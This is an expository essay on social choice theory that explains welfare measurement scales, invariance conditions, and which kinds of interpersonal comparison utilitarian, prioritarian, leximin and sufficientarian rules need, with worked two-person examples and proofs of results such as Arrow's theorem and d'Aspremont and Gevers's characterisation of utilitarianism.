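# What utilitarian, prioritarian, leximin and sufficientarian rules require of welfare measurement and comparison

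## What information do welfare numbers carry?

Social choice theory, a part of economics and philosophy, studies how to get from facts about individuals to a judgement about the group. Much of it concerns voting, and another part concerns welfare. Almost any policy leaves some individuals better off and others worse off than its alternatives would, so someone has to judge which outcome is best overall. Four kinds of rule for making that judgement matter most. Utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of welfare. Leximin compares the worst-off positions first, and the second worst-off only to break a tie. Prioritarianism also adds up benefits, but gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Sufficientarianism gives priority to individuals below a threshold of having enough.

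All four rules use numbers that represent how well off each individual is, so they can use only the information those numbers carry. Economists have disagreed since the 1930s about how much information that is. Earlier economists in Jeremy Bentham's tradition had freely weighed one person's gain against another's loss. Lionel Robbins then argued that such comparisons had no scientific basis, since "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen recounts how economists came to accept Robbins's view and how Kenneth Arrow carried it into the founding work of modern social choice theory in 1951. Arrow considered rules that use only each individual's ranking of the options, and he proved that none except a dictatorship meets a few mild conditions. In 1970 Sen proposed a framework that adds richer kinds of information one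 at a time, to show what each makes possible.

### Scales of measurement

The ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale. The number for 90 degrees Fahrenheit is twice the number for 45, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2 degrees, and the higher number is about four and a half times the lower. Neither ratio is the true one, because the zero of each scale is a convention. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. The rise from 45 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit is three times the rise from 45 to 60, and in Celsius it is still three times (25 degrees against 8.3). The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* uses the same pair of scales to make the general point that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

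Mass has a natural zero, and only the size of its unit is a convention. A ten-kilogram stone therefore has twice the mass of a five-kilogram one, whether we measure in kilograms or pounds. Numbers for the hardness of minerals carry less information. Geologists assign them according to which minerals scratch which, so any other numbers in the same order would serve as well.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales along these lines. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* summarizes his classification, listing hardness as ordinal, Celsius temperature as interval, and length as ratio. The types differ in how freely one may rewrite the numbers. An ordinal scale allows any strictly increasing transformation. An interval scale, which economists usually call cardinal, allows only changes of zero and unit, so that w becomes a + bw, with b positive. A ratio scale allows only a change of unit, so that w becomes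 bw. An absolute scale, such as the number of people in a room, allows no change.

Welfare has no agreed scale of any of these types, so no single number is "the" welfare of an individual. As Morreau and Weymark (2016) point out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, saying that someone's welfare is 5 is like giving a length without a unit. Two stones can be weighed on the same balance, but two individuals' welfare may be measured on different scales, like temperatures read from two unlabelled thermometers, one in Fahrenheit and the other in Celsius. One therefore has to settle separately what the numbers mean within a single life and what they mean between lives.

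### From a welfare profile to a ranking

Sen's framework starts from a finite set of individuals and a set of at least three options. A welfare profile assigns a number wᵢ(x) to each individual i in each option x. The list of everyone's numbers in one option is a welfare vector. A social welfare functional is a rule that takes a welfare profile and returns a ranking of the options. The ranking must be transitive and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of options.

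The numbers can measure happiness or satisfied preferences, but they can also be an index of a person's resources, or of what she is able to do and be. Because the same apparatus works in each case, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, prefer the term "individual evaluation functions". They stress that someone has to choose the numbers before the theory can be applied, and that reasonable observers may choose differently.

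An example with two individuals, A and B, is enough for most purposes. Option x = (5, 4) gives A a welfare of 5 and B a welfare of 4. Option y = (1, 9) gives A 1 and B 9.

Suppose that the only fact behind these four numbers is who is better off than whom. Then x = (50, 40) and y = (−3, 1000) would describe the situation equally well, since B in y still comes first, followed by A in x, B in x and A in y. A rule that ranked the options one way on the old numbers and the other way on the new ones would be responding to notation. An admissible transformation is a change of the welfare numbers that leaves all the information they carry unchanged. The matching invariance condition requires a rule to give the same ranking before and after every admissible transformation. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, puts it in terms of sets: the assumption about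 information sorts all possible profiles into bundles of equivalent ones, and the rule must return one ranking per bundle. (Morreau and Weymark object that the condition, as Sen's framework applies it, also covers real changes in welfare that happen to alter the numbers in the same way.)

The classes below follow the definitions of d'Aspremont and Gevers and of Blackorby and Bossert's *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004). Roberts calls the absolute case total comparability. Every multiplier b is positive, and every φ is a strictly increasing function.

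| Class | wᵢ may become | What stays true of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | φᵢ(wᵢ), with a separate function for each individual | A is better off in x, B in y |
| Cardinal, no comparison | aᵢ + bᵢwᵢ | The same; with a third option, also the relative size of one individual's own gains |
| Unit comparability | aᵢ + bwᵢ | In a move from x to y, A loses 4 for every 5 that B gains |
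| Level comparability | φ(wᵢ), with one function for everyone | From best off to worst off: B in y, A in x, B in x, A in y |
| Full cardinal comparability | a + bwᵢ | The order of levels and all ratios of differences: the gap between A and B is eight times as wide in y as in x |
| Translation scale | a + wᵢ | All of that, and the gap in y is 8 units of a fixed size |
| Ratio scale | bwᵢ | The order of levels, the ratios of differences, and the zero: B in y has nine times the welfare of A in y |
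| Absolute | wᵢ, unchanged | Every number as it stands |

In the table, the less information welfare numbers carry, the more transformations are admissible, so the invariance condition is stricter and fewer rules meet it. Allowing comparisons between individuals can add a lot of information. With two individuals, two options (x and y) and no ties, only 4 profiles can be distinguished without such comparisons, because all we know about each individual is whether they prefer x or y. Level comparability raises this to 24, the number of ways to order four numbers.

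The classes cannot all be ranked by how much information they carry. Unit comparability and level comparability each carry information that the other lacks, and full cardinal comparability includes both. A translation scale adds a fixed unit to full cardinal comparability and a ratio scale adds a fixed zero, so neither includes the other. Roberts interprets the zero as an independent norm for judging a life, for instance the level above which an extra individual would make a population better. Ratios are hard to interpret when some numbers are positive and others negative. d'Aspremont and Gevers give the example of a firm with one division in profit and another making a loss, where nobody would divide one result by the other. They therefore define ratio-scale comparability only for profiles in which all the numbers have the same sign, while Blackorby and Bossert allow mixed signs.

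To find out which information a rule relies on, one can transform the welfare numbers and check whether the rule's verdict changes. The product rule, which is not one of the four, multiplies people's welfare numbers together. In the example, where x is (5, 4) and y is (1, 9), it ranks x higher, by 20 to 9. Multiplying all of A's numbers by 100 multiplies both products by 100, so x still ranks higher. Adding 20 to everyone's numbers changes the options to (25, 24) and (21, 29), with products of 600 and 609, so y ranks higher. The product rule therefore needs a fixed zero but not a common unit.

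A zero that is common to everyone but otherwise arbitrary adds no usable information to cardinal measurement without interpersonal comparison, as d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977) proved in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. In this case wᵢ may become a + bᵢwᵢ, with one shift for everyone and a separate multiplier for each individual. A rule whose ranking is unchanged by each such transformation must also be unchanged by several in a row, and together they can produce a different shift for each individual. To reach aᵢ + bᵢwᵢ, one can choose a number t smaller than every aᵢ, multiply each individual's welfare by bᵢ/(aᵢ − t), add 1 for everyone, multiply by aᵢ − t, and add t for everyone. Each step is admissible.

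### The four rules as formulas

Write Σ for a sum over all individuals.

- Utilitarianism: x is at least as good as y if and only if Σ wᵢ(x) ≥ Σ wᵢ(y).
- Leximin: arrange each welfare vector from lowest to highest, w₍₁₎ ≤ w₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ w₍ₙ₎. Then x is better than y if and only if x has the higher number at the first position where the two arranged vectors differ. If they differ nowhere, x and y are equally good.
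- Prioritarianism: x is at least as good as y if and only if Σ g(wᵢ(x)) ≥ Σ g(wᵢ(y)), where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave.
- Sufficientarianism: for a threshold t, x is better than y if Σ max(0, t − wᵢ(x)) < Σ max(0, t − wᵢ(y)), that is, if the total shortfall below t is smaller. A simpler version counts the individuals below t. Either version needs a further criterion for ties.

In the example, utilitarianism picks y, because 10 is more than 9. Leximin picks x, because the worst-off position has 4 in x and 1 in y. A sufficientarian with a threshold of 3 also picks x, because nobody falls short in x, while A falls short by 2 in y.

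Prioritarianism cannot rank x and y until someone chooses the transformation g. With the square root, x scores higher, 4.24 to 4. With g(w) = w^0.9, which is only slightly concave, y scores higher, 8.22 to 7.74. Blackorby and Bossert call any rule that adds up transformed welfare "generalised utilitarianism". Prioritarian rules are the ones whose transformation is strictly concave.

The function g is distinct from the diminishing value of money, though the two are easily confused. A utilitarian may well favour an equal distribution of income because an extra pound adds less to the welfare of the rich than to that of the poor. The welfare numbers already reflect this concave relation between income and welfare before any rule applies. A prioritarian applies g to welfare itself, and so gives less weight to a gain in welfare for the better off than to an equally large gain for the worse off.

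### The axioms

The theorems about these rules combine an invariance condition with ethical or structural axioms. Six of them recur.

- Strong Pareto: if everyone is at least as well off in x as in y, then x is at least as good; if someone is also better off in x, then x is better.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which individual has which welfare level, so (5, 4) and (4, 5) are equally good.
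- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of x and y depends only on the welfare numbers in x and y, whatever the numbers in other options.
- Separability: individuals who are equally well off in both options do not affect the ranking, however high or low their welfare is.
- Continuity: if each of a series of vectors is at least as good as v, and the series converges on u, then u is at least as good as v, and likewise with "at most" for "at least".
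- Pigou–Dalton: a transfer of welfare from a better-off to a worse-off individual, in which one gains exactly what the other loses and their order does not reverse, does not make things worse. On a strict version it makes things better.

Utilitarianism satisfies all six, though it meets only the weak form of Pigou–Dalton, because a transfer leaves the sum unchanged. Leximin fails continuity. It ranks (x, 5) above (0, 9) for every positive x, however small, but at the limit, where x = 0, it ranks (0, 9) above (0, 5).

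Some axioms themselves presuppose welfare comparisons. The Pigou–Dalton principle, for example, makes sense only if we can tell who is better off and whether one person's gain equals the other's loss, so using it assumes that both welfare levels and welfare differences can be compared between people.

If a rule satisfies strong Pareto and independence and returns a ranking for every possible profile, then it amounts to a single ranking of welfare vectors. The names and descriptions of options make no difference, so the rule needs only the vectors (5, 4) and (1, 9) to rank two options that have them. Economists call this result the welfarism theorem. To prove it, suppose x and y have the vectors u and v in one profile, while two other options, x′ and y′, have the same vectors in a second profile. Construct a third profile in which x and x′ both have u, and y and y′ both have v. By independence,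 x and y rank there as they do in the first profile, and x′ and y′ as they do in the second. By strong Pareto, applied in both directions, x is exactly as good as x′ in the third profile, and y is exactly as good as y′. So the ranking of x and y in the first profile must match that of x′ and y′ in the second. When the two pairs overlap, the same argument works with an extra option, which is why the framework assumes at least three.

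### Two senses of "needs"

Textbook summaries often state that utilitarianism needs comparable units of welfare and leximin needs comparable levels. This can mean either of two things, each requiring different evidence.

In one sense, a rule needs information X if its verdicts stay the same under every transformation of the welfare numbers that preserves X, but change under some transformation that preserves less. This is a claim about compatibility, and we can test it with algebra on the rule's formula, as with the product rule above, without any ethical premise.

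The other claim, a characterisation, is that the rule is the only one that satisfies a given list of axioms when X is all the information there is. Proving this takes a theorem about every possible rule, and the result is only as persuasive as the axioms. Sen describes the method as a kind of brinkmanship. The theorist adds axioms that each eliminate some rules, and has to stop when exactly one rule is left, before reaching an impossibility, where no rule satisfies all the axioms.

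Leximin's verdicts depend only on the order of welfare levels, so they stay the same under every transformation that level comparability allows. The same is true of its mirror image, leximax, which compares the best-off positions first and would choose y in the example. Level comparability therefore does not by itself lead to leximin, and in 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers needed a separate axiom, "minimal equity", to exclude leximax and complete their characterisation of leximin.

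Utilitarianism and leximin are both compatible with the richer information that full cardinal comparability provides, as Blackorby and Bossert note. Choosing between them therefore requires a further axiom. Continuity can settle the choice in favour of utilitarianism, but someone who sees no ethical force in continuity may accept the formal results about both rules and still reject this reason for choosing utilitarianism.

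## Can a rule do without comparisons between individuals?

Suppose we know which options are better for A and which are better for B, but nothing that links A's welfare to B's. Arrow's theorem, in Sen's framework, applies to rules that give a ranking for every welfare profile, satisfy strong Pareto and independence, and keep the same ranking when we apply a separate increasing transformation to each individual's welfare numbers. Every such rule has a dictator, meaning an individual for whom the following holds: whenever one option is better than another for that individual, the rule ranks it higher, however bad it is for everyone else.

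The proof is short for two individuals, A and B. By the welfarism theorem, the rule amounts to a ranking of welfare vectors. A is better off in (5, 4) and B is better off in (1, 9). Separate increasing transformations can turn A's 5 and 1 into any two numbers in the same order, and likewise B's 4 and 9. The ranking of this pair therefore determines the ranking of every pair where A is better off in one vector and B in the other. Either the vector that is better for A always ranks higher, or the one that is better for B always does, or the two are always equally good. The last case is impossible, because (5, 4) and (6, 5) would then each be exactly as good as (1, 9), and hence as good as each other, although both individuals are better off in (6, 5). So the same individual's welfare decides every conflict, and where there is no conflict, strong Pareto also ranks a vector higher if that individual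 is better off in it.

In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers use a different argument that covers any number of individuals. They first show that a rule of this kind must rank options by some weighted sum of welfare whenever the weighted sums differ. If two individuals with positive weight disagree, multiplying one individual's numbers by a large enough factor would reverse the order of the sums. But this multiplication is admissible, so it must not change the ranking. Therefore only one individual can have positive weight, and that individual is a dictator. When the dictator is equally well off in both options, the same argument applies to the remaining individuals, so a second dictator decides those cases, then a third, and so on.

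Anonymity rules out dictatorship, since only a name distinguishes the dictator from anyone else. All four rules are anonymous, so none of them can work without comparisons between individuals. In the example, doubling A's numbers changes x to (10, 4) and y to (2, 9), and the utilitarian verdict switches from y to x. Adding 10 to A's numbers instead changes x to (15, 4) and y to (11, 9), and the leximin verdict switches from x to y.

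### Why cardinal numbers do not help

Arrow's assumptions leave out how much each individual gains or loses, so one might hope that cardinal measurement would solve the problem. If a third option gives B 24, then on a cardinal scale B gains three times as much in moving from y to that option (15) as in moving from x to y (5). This ratio stays the same whatever zero and unit we choose for B's scale.

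The comparison of gains uses three options, but independence requires the ranking of x and y to depend only on the numbers in x and y. Each person then has just two numbers, which give one gain and no other gain to compare it with. A change of zero and unit can turn B's 4 and 9 into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000. In general, it can turn them into any two numbers that an increasing transformation could. A rule that satisfies independence and is unaffected by changes of zero and unit must therefore be unaffected by every increasing transformation. This is Theorem 2 of d'Aspremont and Gevers, who credit the argument to Sen, and it brings back dictatorship. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) cites Sen's comment that cardinality alone does not seem to solve the problem.

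With four or more options, independence is not weakened by letting the ranking within any group of three options depend on all the numbers in that group. D'Aspremont and Gevers show this by adapting an argument from Julian Blau. Suppose two profiles agree on x and y, and let c and d be two other options. A third profile can match the first on x, y and c, and the second on x, y and d. The relaxed condition then requires the same ranking of x and y in all three profiles, so the original condition still holds.

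Theorem 1 shows that a common but movable zero adds nothing to separate cardinal scales. This is surprising, because a shared zero looks like a first step towards comparing levels. As the economist Avinash Dixit pointed out, reversing a change of common zero and separate units takes a different kind of transformation. Reversing a + bᵢw means subtracting a and dividing by bᵢ, which introduces a shift of −a/bᵢ that differs between individuals. Unlike Theorem 2, this result does not depend on independence. Together, the two theorems show that ordinal scales, separate cardinal scales, and separate cardinal scales with a movable common zero all carry the same information for a rule that satisfies independence.

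### A fixed zero for each individual

The argument for Theorem 2 fails if the zero is fixed. We can draw a straight line through any two points only if we can choose both its slope and its height at zero. If we can change only the unit, B's 4 and 9 can become 40 and 90 but not 0 and 1, because their ratio must stay the same.

The product rule uses these ratios. In the move from x to y, A's welfare falls by a factor of 5 and B's rises by a factor of 2.25, so the rule ranks x above y whatever the units. But if we lower both of B's numbers by 3.5, the options become (5, 0.5) and (1, 5.5), and y has the larger product, 5.5 against 2.5.

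In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if welfare numbers are positive and each person's scale has a fixed zero and a separately chosen unit, the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity is to rank outcomes by the product of the numbers. Multiplying someone's welfare by b adds log b to its logarithm, so taking logarithms turns the freedom to choose each person's unit into the freedom to choose each person's origin. The only remaining rule is then the sum of the logarithms, which gives the same ranking as the product. Economists often present Arrow's theorem as a choice between allowing interpersonal comparisons and giving up independence. Baccelli points out that the product rule does neither in the usual sense, because it relies instead on stronger measurement within each life.

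He considers the restriction to positive numbers innocuous. That seems fair for a logical result, but a rule for actual decisions may have to rank lives with negative welfare, and the product can rank these wrongly. It ranks (−2, −3) above (1, 1), by 6 to 1, although both individuals are worse off in the first. A single zero is also a problem, since (0, 4) and (0, 9) have the same product but strong Pareto requires the second to rank higher.

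John Nash introduced the product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems, measuring each individual's gain from a status quo. Subtracting the status quo removes the need for a fixed zero, so separate cardinal scales are enough, but the ranking of x and y then depends on a third option, the status quo. The rule ranks x above y if the status quo is (0, 0), but y above x if it is (0, 3.5), for the same reason as before. If the status quo is (2, 3), the rule does not rank x against y, because y leaves A worse off and the rule ranks only options that improve on the status quo for everyone.

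These limits matter less where the status quo is clearly the worst outcome for everyone. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, study how much a group loses when its members each pursue their own interest. They measure this loss as the ratio of the best attainable welfare to the welfare in the worst equilibrium. In their example, tripling one player's utility numbers changes the ratio from 1.5 to 1.625 if welfare is a sum, but leaves it at 2.25 if welfare is a product. They assume a baseline where nobody receives any resources and every player is worse off than in any other outcome, and they weaken independence so that the ranking of other outcomes can depend on this baseline.

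### Scoring from worst to best

Another approach, relative utilitarianism, gives each individual's worst option a score of 0 and best option a score of 1, scores the others in proportion, and adds up the scores across individuals. The scores don't depend on the zero or unit of an individual's scale, so this rule too needs only separate cardinal scales. In the example, x and y tie because each is best for one individual and worst for the other. The table shows what happens when a third option is added.

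| Available options | A's scores for x and y | B's scores for x and y | Totals for x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| x, y and z = (0, 24) | 1 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.45 |
| x, y and q = (−3, 3) | 1 and 0.5 | 0.17 and 1 | 1.17 and 1.5 |

Nobody's welfare in x or y has changed, yet x wins in the second row and y in the third. The third row is more troubling because q is the worst option for both individuals. Arrow raised this objection, but d'Aspremont and Gevers note that it loses much of its force if the set of options already includes the worst outcome imaginable for each individual. Someone then has to specify those outcomes, and the scores depend on which ones they choose.

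Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, hold that a rule must violate independence to take strength of preference into account. They work with preferences over lotteries, which show how large a person's gains are relative to one another. They weaken Arrow's axioms, chiefly by dropping the part of independence that makes the ranking insensitive to intensity, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms. They conclude that a satisfactory rule is possible without interpersonal comparability.

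The Borda count, a voting method, needs only ordinal information. It scores an option by counting how many options each individual ranks below it and adding up the counts. d'Aspremont and Gevers give an example that makes it look unfit for judging welfare. Three selfish people divide a cake, and in every available division the first gets less than a third while the other two share the rest equally. A division that gives the first person less is lower in that person's ranking and higher, by as many places, in the other two. The Borda count therefore scores a division higher the less it gives the poorest person. d'Aspremont and Gevers think relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility from 0 to 1 before adding, fares better because it preserves information about diminishing gains. It can favour a division in the middle, but it still gives the division that is worst for the poorest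 person a total of 2 and the one that is best for that person a total of 1.

### Do comparisons come back in?

Many social choice theorists take such rules to show that comparisons are sufficient for escaping dictatorship but not necessary. Baccelli disagrees, arguing that once we measure welfare on separate cardinal scales, some facts become comparable between individuals without any further assumption. When z is available, y lies a fifth of the way up A's range and a quarter of the way up B's, whatever zeros and units we choose. Relative utilitarianism compares such ratios, which are facts about welfare. The Borda count compares positions in rankings, which Baccelli classes as another kind of personal data. Independence prevents a rule from using either, so giving it up is a way of allowing comparisons. Arrow had come to a similar view by 1967, when he wrote that irrelevant alternatives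 "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already granted that social choice needs comparisons of something, but thought the point not very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that his claim is more specific: a non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the Pareto principle must compare either welfare data or other data about individuals, and mere names do not count. (His argument for the second half covers most known rules that violate independence, but not all.)

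The two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree largely about what counts as a comparison. For someone who has to choose a rule, a more pressing problem is that the algebra gives no reason to count the whole range between A's worst and best options as equal to B's. Relative utilitarianism assigns each range a value of 1, even if A's best and worst options differ by a minor inconvenience and B's differ by decades of illness.

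### Hausman's argument about preferences

Defenders of zero-one scoring have usually defended this equal treatment as fair. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that anyone who identifies welfare with the satisfaction of preferences is committed to it, whether or not it is fair. On that theory, a utility number only records how high an option stands in someone's ranking. If the ranking is ordinal, we can identify its top and bottom, but there is no fact about whether an option in the middle of one person's ranking stands higher than an option in the middle of another's. Counting the options above and below does not settle this, because the count depends on how finely we describe the options. A cardinal scale without limits does not allow the comparison either, because everyone's options are infinitely far from both ends.

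That leaves cardinal scales with a top and a bottom. Two people at the bottom of their scales have none of their preferences satisfied, so neither can be lower than the other. Two people at the top are equal because all their preferences are satisfied. Anyone who insists that one person's bottom is worse, for instance because it involves more pain, is appealing to something other than preference satisfaction. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, feasible or not, so a new item on the agenda does not change the scores the way z and q did above.

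Comparing people by their positions on their own preference scales makes welfare depend on imagination. Suppose two people live in identical flats and are equally content, but one of them has dreamt of palaces. Her flat is further from the top of her scale, so she may count as worse off and have a stronger claim to help. Hausman found such results morally unacceptable. He concluded that we should reject the preference theory of welfare, because morality needs interpersonal comparisons and the theory allows only this kind. Restricting the theory to informed or rational preferences might remove some extravagant wishes, but in his view it would not make the comparisons plausible.

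Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a note that shares its main title with Hausman's article, contests two steps in his argument. She argues that he does not show that zero-one scoring is the only way to compare preferences. She also objects to the principle that a theory of welfare is untenable if it does not permit ethically acceptable comparisons, because it would also undermine other plausible theories of the good. A theory that identifies welfare with pleasure might be vulnerable, for example, because it has to explain how to compare the intensity of different people's pleasures. Her note does not focus on Hausman's remaining premise, that zero-one scoring is unfair, so a preference theorist who follows her still needs either another method of comparison or a defence of zero-one scoring.

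## Why does utilitarianism need a common unit?

Relative utilitarianism constructs a unit for each individual from that individual's best and worst options. Ordinary utilitarianism adds up the welfare numbers as they stand, so its verdicts depend on the units already in use. They do not depend on the origins. If we add 100 to all of A's numbers, the totals for x = (5, 4) and y = (1, 9) rise from 9 and 10 to 109 and 110, and y still ranks higher by 1. Any other constant would cancel out in the same way, because it enters the total of every option. (This assumes that the same individuals exist in every option. If y contained an extra individual, a change in that individual's origin would affect only one total, so comparing populations of different sizes requires a zero point.)

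Units do not cancel out. Doubling A's numbers reversed the verdict, and so does doubling the size of B's unit, which halves B's numbers and gives totals of 7 for x and 5.5 for y. In the move from x to y, A loses 4 units and B gains 5, so y is better only if one of B's units is worth more than four-fifths of one of A's. This exchange rate between units is the only fact about how A's welfare compares with B's that utilitarianism needs.

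### The theorem and its proof

Utilitarianism is therefore compatible with unit comparability. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers also proved (Theorem 3) that when welfare numbers carry only the information that unit comparability allows, utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. They called the theorem a straightforward adaptation of a result by John Milnor about decisions under uncertainty.

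*Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951) compares criteria for choosing an action when its payoff depends on something unknown, such as the weather. Each action has a list of payoffs, one for each possible state of the world, just as each option has a list of welfare numbers, one for each individual. If every action's payoff in rain rose by 10, that seems to be no reason to rank the actions differently. If we accept this principle, treat all states alike and prefer actions with higher payoffs in every state, we have to rank actions by the sum of their payoffs, as if all states were equally likely. With individuals in place of states, the same reasoning leads us to rank options by total welfare, giving everyone equal weight.

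By the welfarism theorem, we need only consider welfare vectors in the proof for two individuals. For any number t, we compare (t, −t) with (0, 0), which has the same total.

1. Suppose (t, −t) were better than (0, 0). Unit comparability lets us shift each individual's origin separately, so we can subtract t from A's numbers and add t to B's. The ranking must stay the same, so (0, 0) would be better than (−t, t).
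2. By anonymity, (−t, t) is exactly as good as (t, −t). So (0, 0) would be better than (t, −t), which contradicts the supposition.
3. If we suppose instead that (0, 0) is better, the same shift leads to a contradiction in the other direction. The two vectors are therefore equally good.
4. Any two vectors with equal totals differ by some t for A and −t for B. Shifting the origins turns them into (t, −t) and (0, 0), so they too are equally good.
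5. If the totals differ, we take half of the difference from each individual in the vector with the larger total. In the example, y = (1, 9) becomes (0.5, 8.5), which has the same total as x and is therefore exactly as good as x. By strong Pareto, y is better than (0.5, 8.5), so y is better than x.

For larger groups, d'Aspremont and Gevers use an argument of Milnor's. The vectors (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7) both add up to 12. Anonymity allows us to arrange each vector from lowest to highest. We then subtract the smaller number at each position from both vectors, which leaves (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Arranging and subtracting again leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and a third round leaves only zeros. No step changes how the two vectors rank against each other, so the original vectors must be equally good. With n individuals, n rounds are always enough to reduce two vectors with the same total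 to zeros.

None of these steps changes the size of a unit, so *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1999) proves a stronger version in which the unit is fixed and only the origins can shift. A rule may then use the absolute size of every gain, but utilitarianism is still the only rule that satisfies the axioms. The common unit makes the sum meaningful, and the freedom to shift each individual's origin excludes all the other rules.

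### Units and weights

The second step of the proof relies on anonymity. Without it, the rule could count a gain for A more heavily than an equal gain for B. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that even without anonymity, a rule must rank options by a weighted sum of welfare, with a positive weight for everyone, if it satisfies strong Pareto and continuity and its ranking stays the same when the origins of individuals' welfare scales shift.

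With two individuals, A and B, a single exchange rate determines the weights. The axioms ensure that, for some number r, the vector (1, −r) is as good as (0, 0), so giving 1 to A and taking r from B makes no difference. Because shifting either person's origin doesn't change the ranking, the same trade makes no difference from any other starting point. A's welfare therefore has r times the weight of B's, and anonymity sets r at 1.

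Suppose A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1. The weighted totals are 14 for x and 11 for y, twice the 7 and 5.5 we obtained by halving B's numbers. Doubling A's weight therefore ranks every pair of options the same way as doubling the size of B's unit. In general, multiplying an individual's numbers by some factor before adding has the same effect as weighting that individual by that factor.

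We therefore cannot tell from a planner's rankings alone whether she favours A or just believes that A's units stand for larger amounts of welfare. Anonymity forbids favouritism only once the units are settled. Before then, a planner could favour A and still satisfy the axiom by measuring A's welfare in a smaller unit. The common utilitarian claim that everyone counts equally has no definite meaning until we know what counts as the same amount of welfare in two lives.

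### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

Critics such as John Rawls and Sen object that utilitarianism ignores how welfare is distributed. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that unit comparability already builds in this disregard for distribution. A critic might rank x = (5, 4) above y = (1, 9) because y leaves A with only 1. If we add 100 to A's numbers, the options become (105, 4) and (101, 9). A is now far better off than B, so the critic has good reason to prefer y, which helps B. But unit comparability treats the old and new numbers as equivalent, so the ranking must stay the same. Assuming unit comparability therefore excludes any rule that gives priority to the badly off, and the proof contains no argument against such priority.

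One could defend the condition by saying that we can compare people's gains but not their levels of welfare. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that full cardinal comparability was the only natural assumption once we allow comparisons between individuals. In 2002, they allowed that unit comparability might appeal to someone who wants to allow as little of such comparison as possible. That wish is a reason for caution about comparing levels, but it does not explain why we could use evidence to compare two people's gains and yet learn nothing from it about which of them is worse off.

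A theorem by Blackorby and colleagues makes the ethical commitment explicit. It assumes only weak Pareto (if everyone is better off, the outcome is better) and incremental equity (a gain of a given size is equally good whoever receives it), with no invariance condition. Moving welfare from one individual to another then makes an outcome neither better nor worse, so (1, 9) is as good as (5, 5), and (5, 4) is as good as (4.5, 4.5). Since everyone is better off in (5, 5) than in (4.5, 4.5), (1, 9) is better than (5, 4). Anyone who thinks a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off will reject incremental equity, and d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many will find it appealing as a principle of equity.

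Utilitarians can reply that the diminishing value of money already leads their rule to favour equal incomes. But the rule guarantees equal incomes only between people who get the same welfare from the same income. Suppose an income of m gives A a welfare of 2√m and gives B, who has a disability, a welfare of √m. The utilitarian division of an income of 100 gives 80 to A and 20 to B. A's welfare is then 17.9 and B's is 4.5, whereas an equal division would give them 14.1 and 7.1. B gets less income because B benefits less from it, even though B would be worse off than A with the same income. The reply therefore does not answer an objection about the distribution of welfare itself.

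A better reply is that we can derive utilitarianism without assuming that welfare levels are incomparable. Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that with at least three individuals and full cardinal comparability, utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and separability. In Blackorby and colleagues' proof, the axioms other than full cardinal comparability imply that the rule adds up some transformation g of each person's welfare. Full cardinal comparability then requires the ranking to stay the same when we change the common zero or unit, and only a straight-line g meets both requirements.

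Given Maskin's theorem, critics of utilitarianism have to dispute other premises. Leximin violates continuity, and some other rules violate separability. One of these gives a weight of 3 to the worst-off position and 2 to each of the two higher positions. It favours the badly off and needs neither a fixed zero nor a fixed unit. But suppose a third individual, C, has the same welfare in x and y. If C has 0, the rule ranks y higher, by 20 to 18, and if C has 10, it ranks x higher, by 42 to 41. Someone who accepts this dependence on C can reject utilitarianism without giving up continuity. A critic can also deny that the zero and unit of welfare are arbitrary, in which case g may be curved. Replacing unit comparability with level comparability in Theorem 3 and adding separability and minimal equity would lead to leximin instead.

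### Where could a common unit come from?

Theorem 3 assumes a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes an interview in which Kenneth Arrow said that he had no objection to adding utilities up "if there's something to add". Zero-one scoring sets a unit by stipulation. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest difference that a person can notice as a psychological unit.

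Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop Edgeworth's idea and argue that consumer choice data are enough to find this unit. Their approach leads to a weighted sum of utilities. If each just noticeable step is one unit, someone who can distinguish twice as many steps between two options counts as gaining twice as much from the same move. That person's interests therefore get more weight, but it is not obvious that someone who notices finer differences has more at stake.

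In August 2026 Caradonna and Raines proposed a more general way to define a unit. Suppose each person's utility equals the number of litres they have of some good, say oil, plus a term that depends on other goods. An extra litre then raises anyone's utility by 1, however much oil they already have. This gives everyone a common unit that exists outside their minds, so a gain of 3 always equals the value of three more litres.

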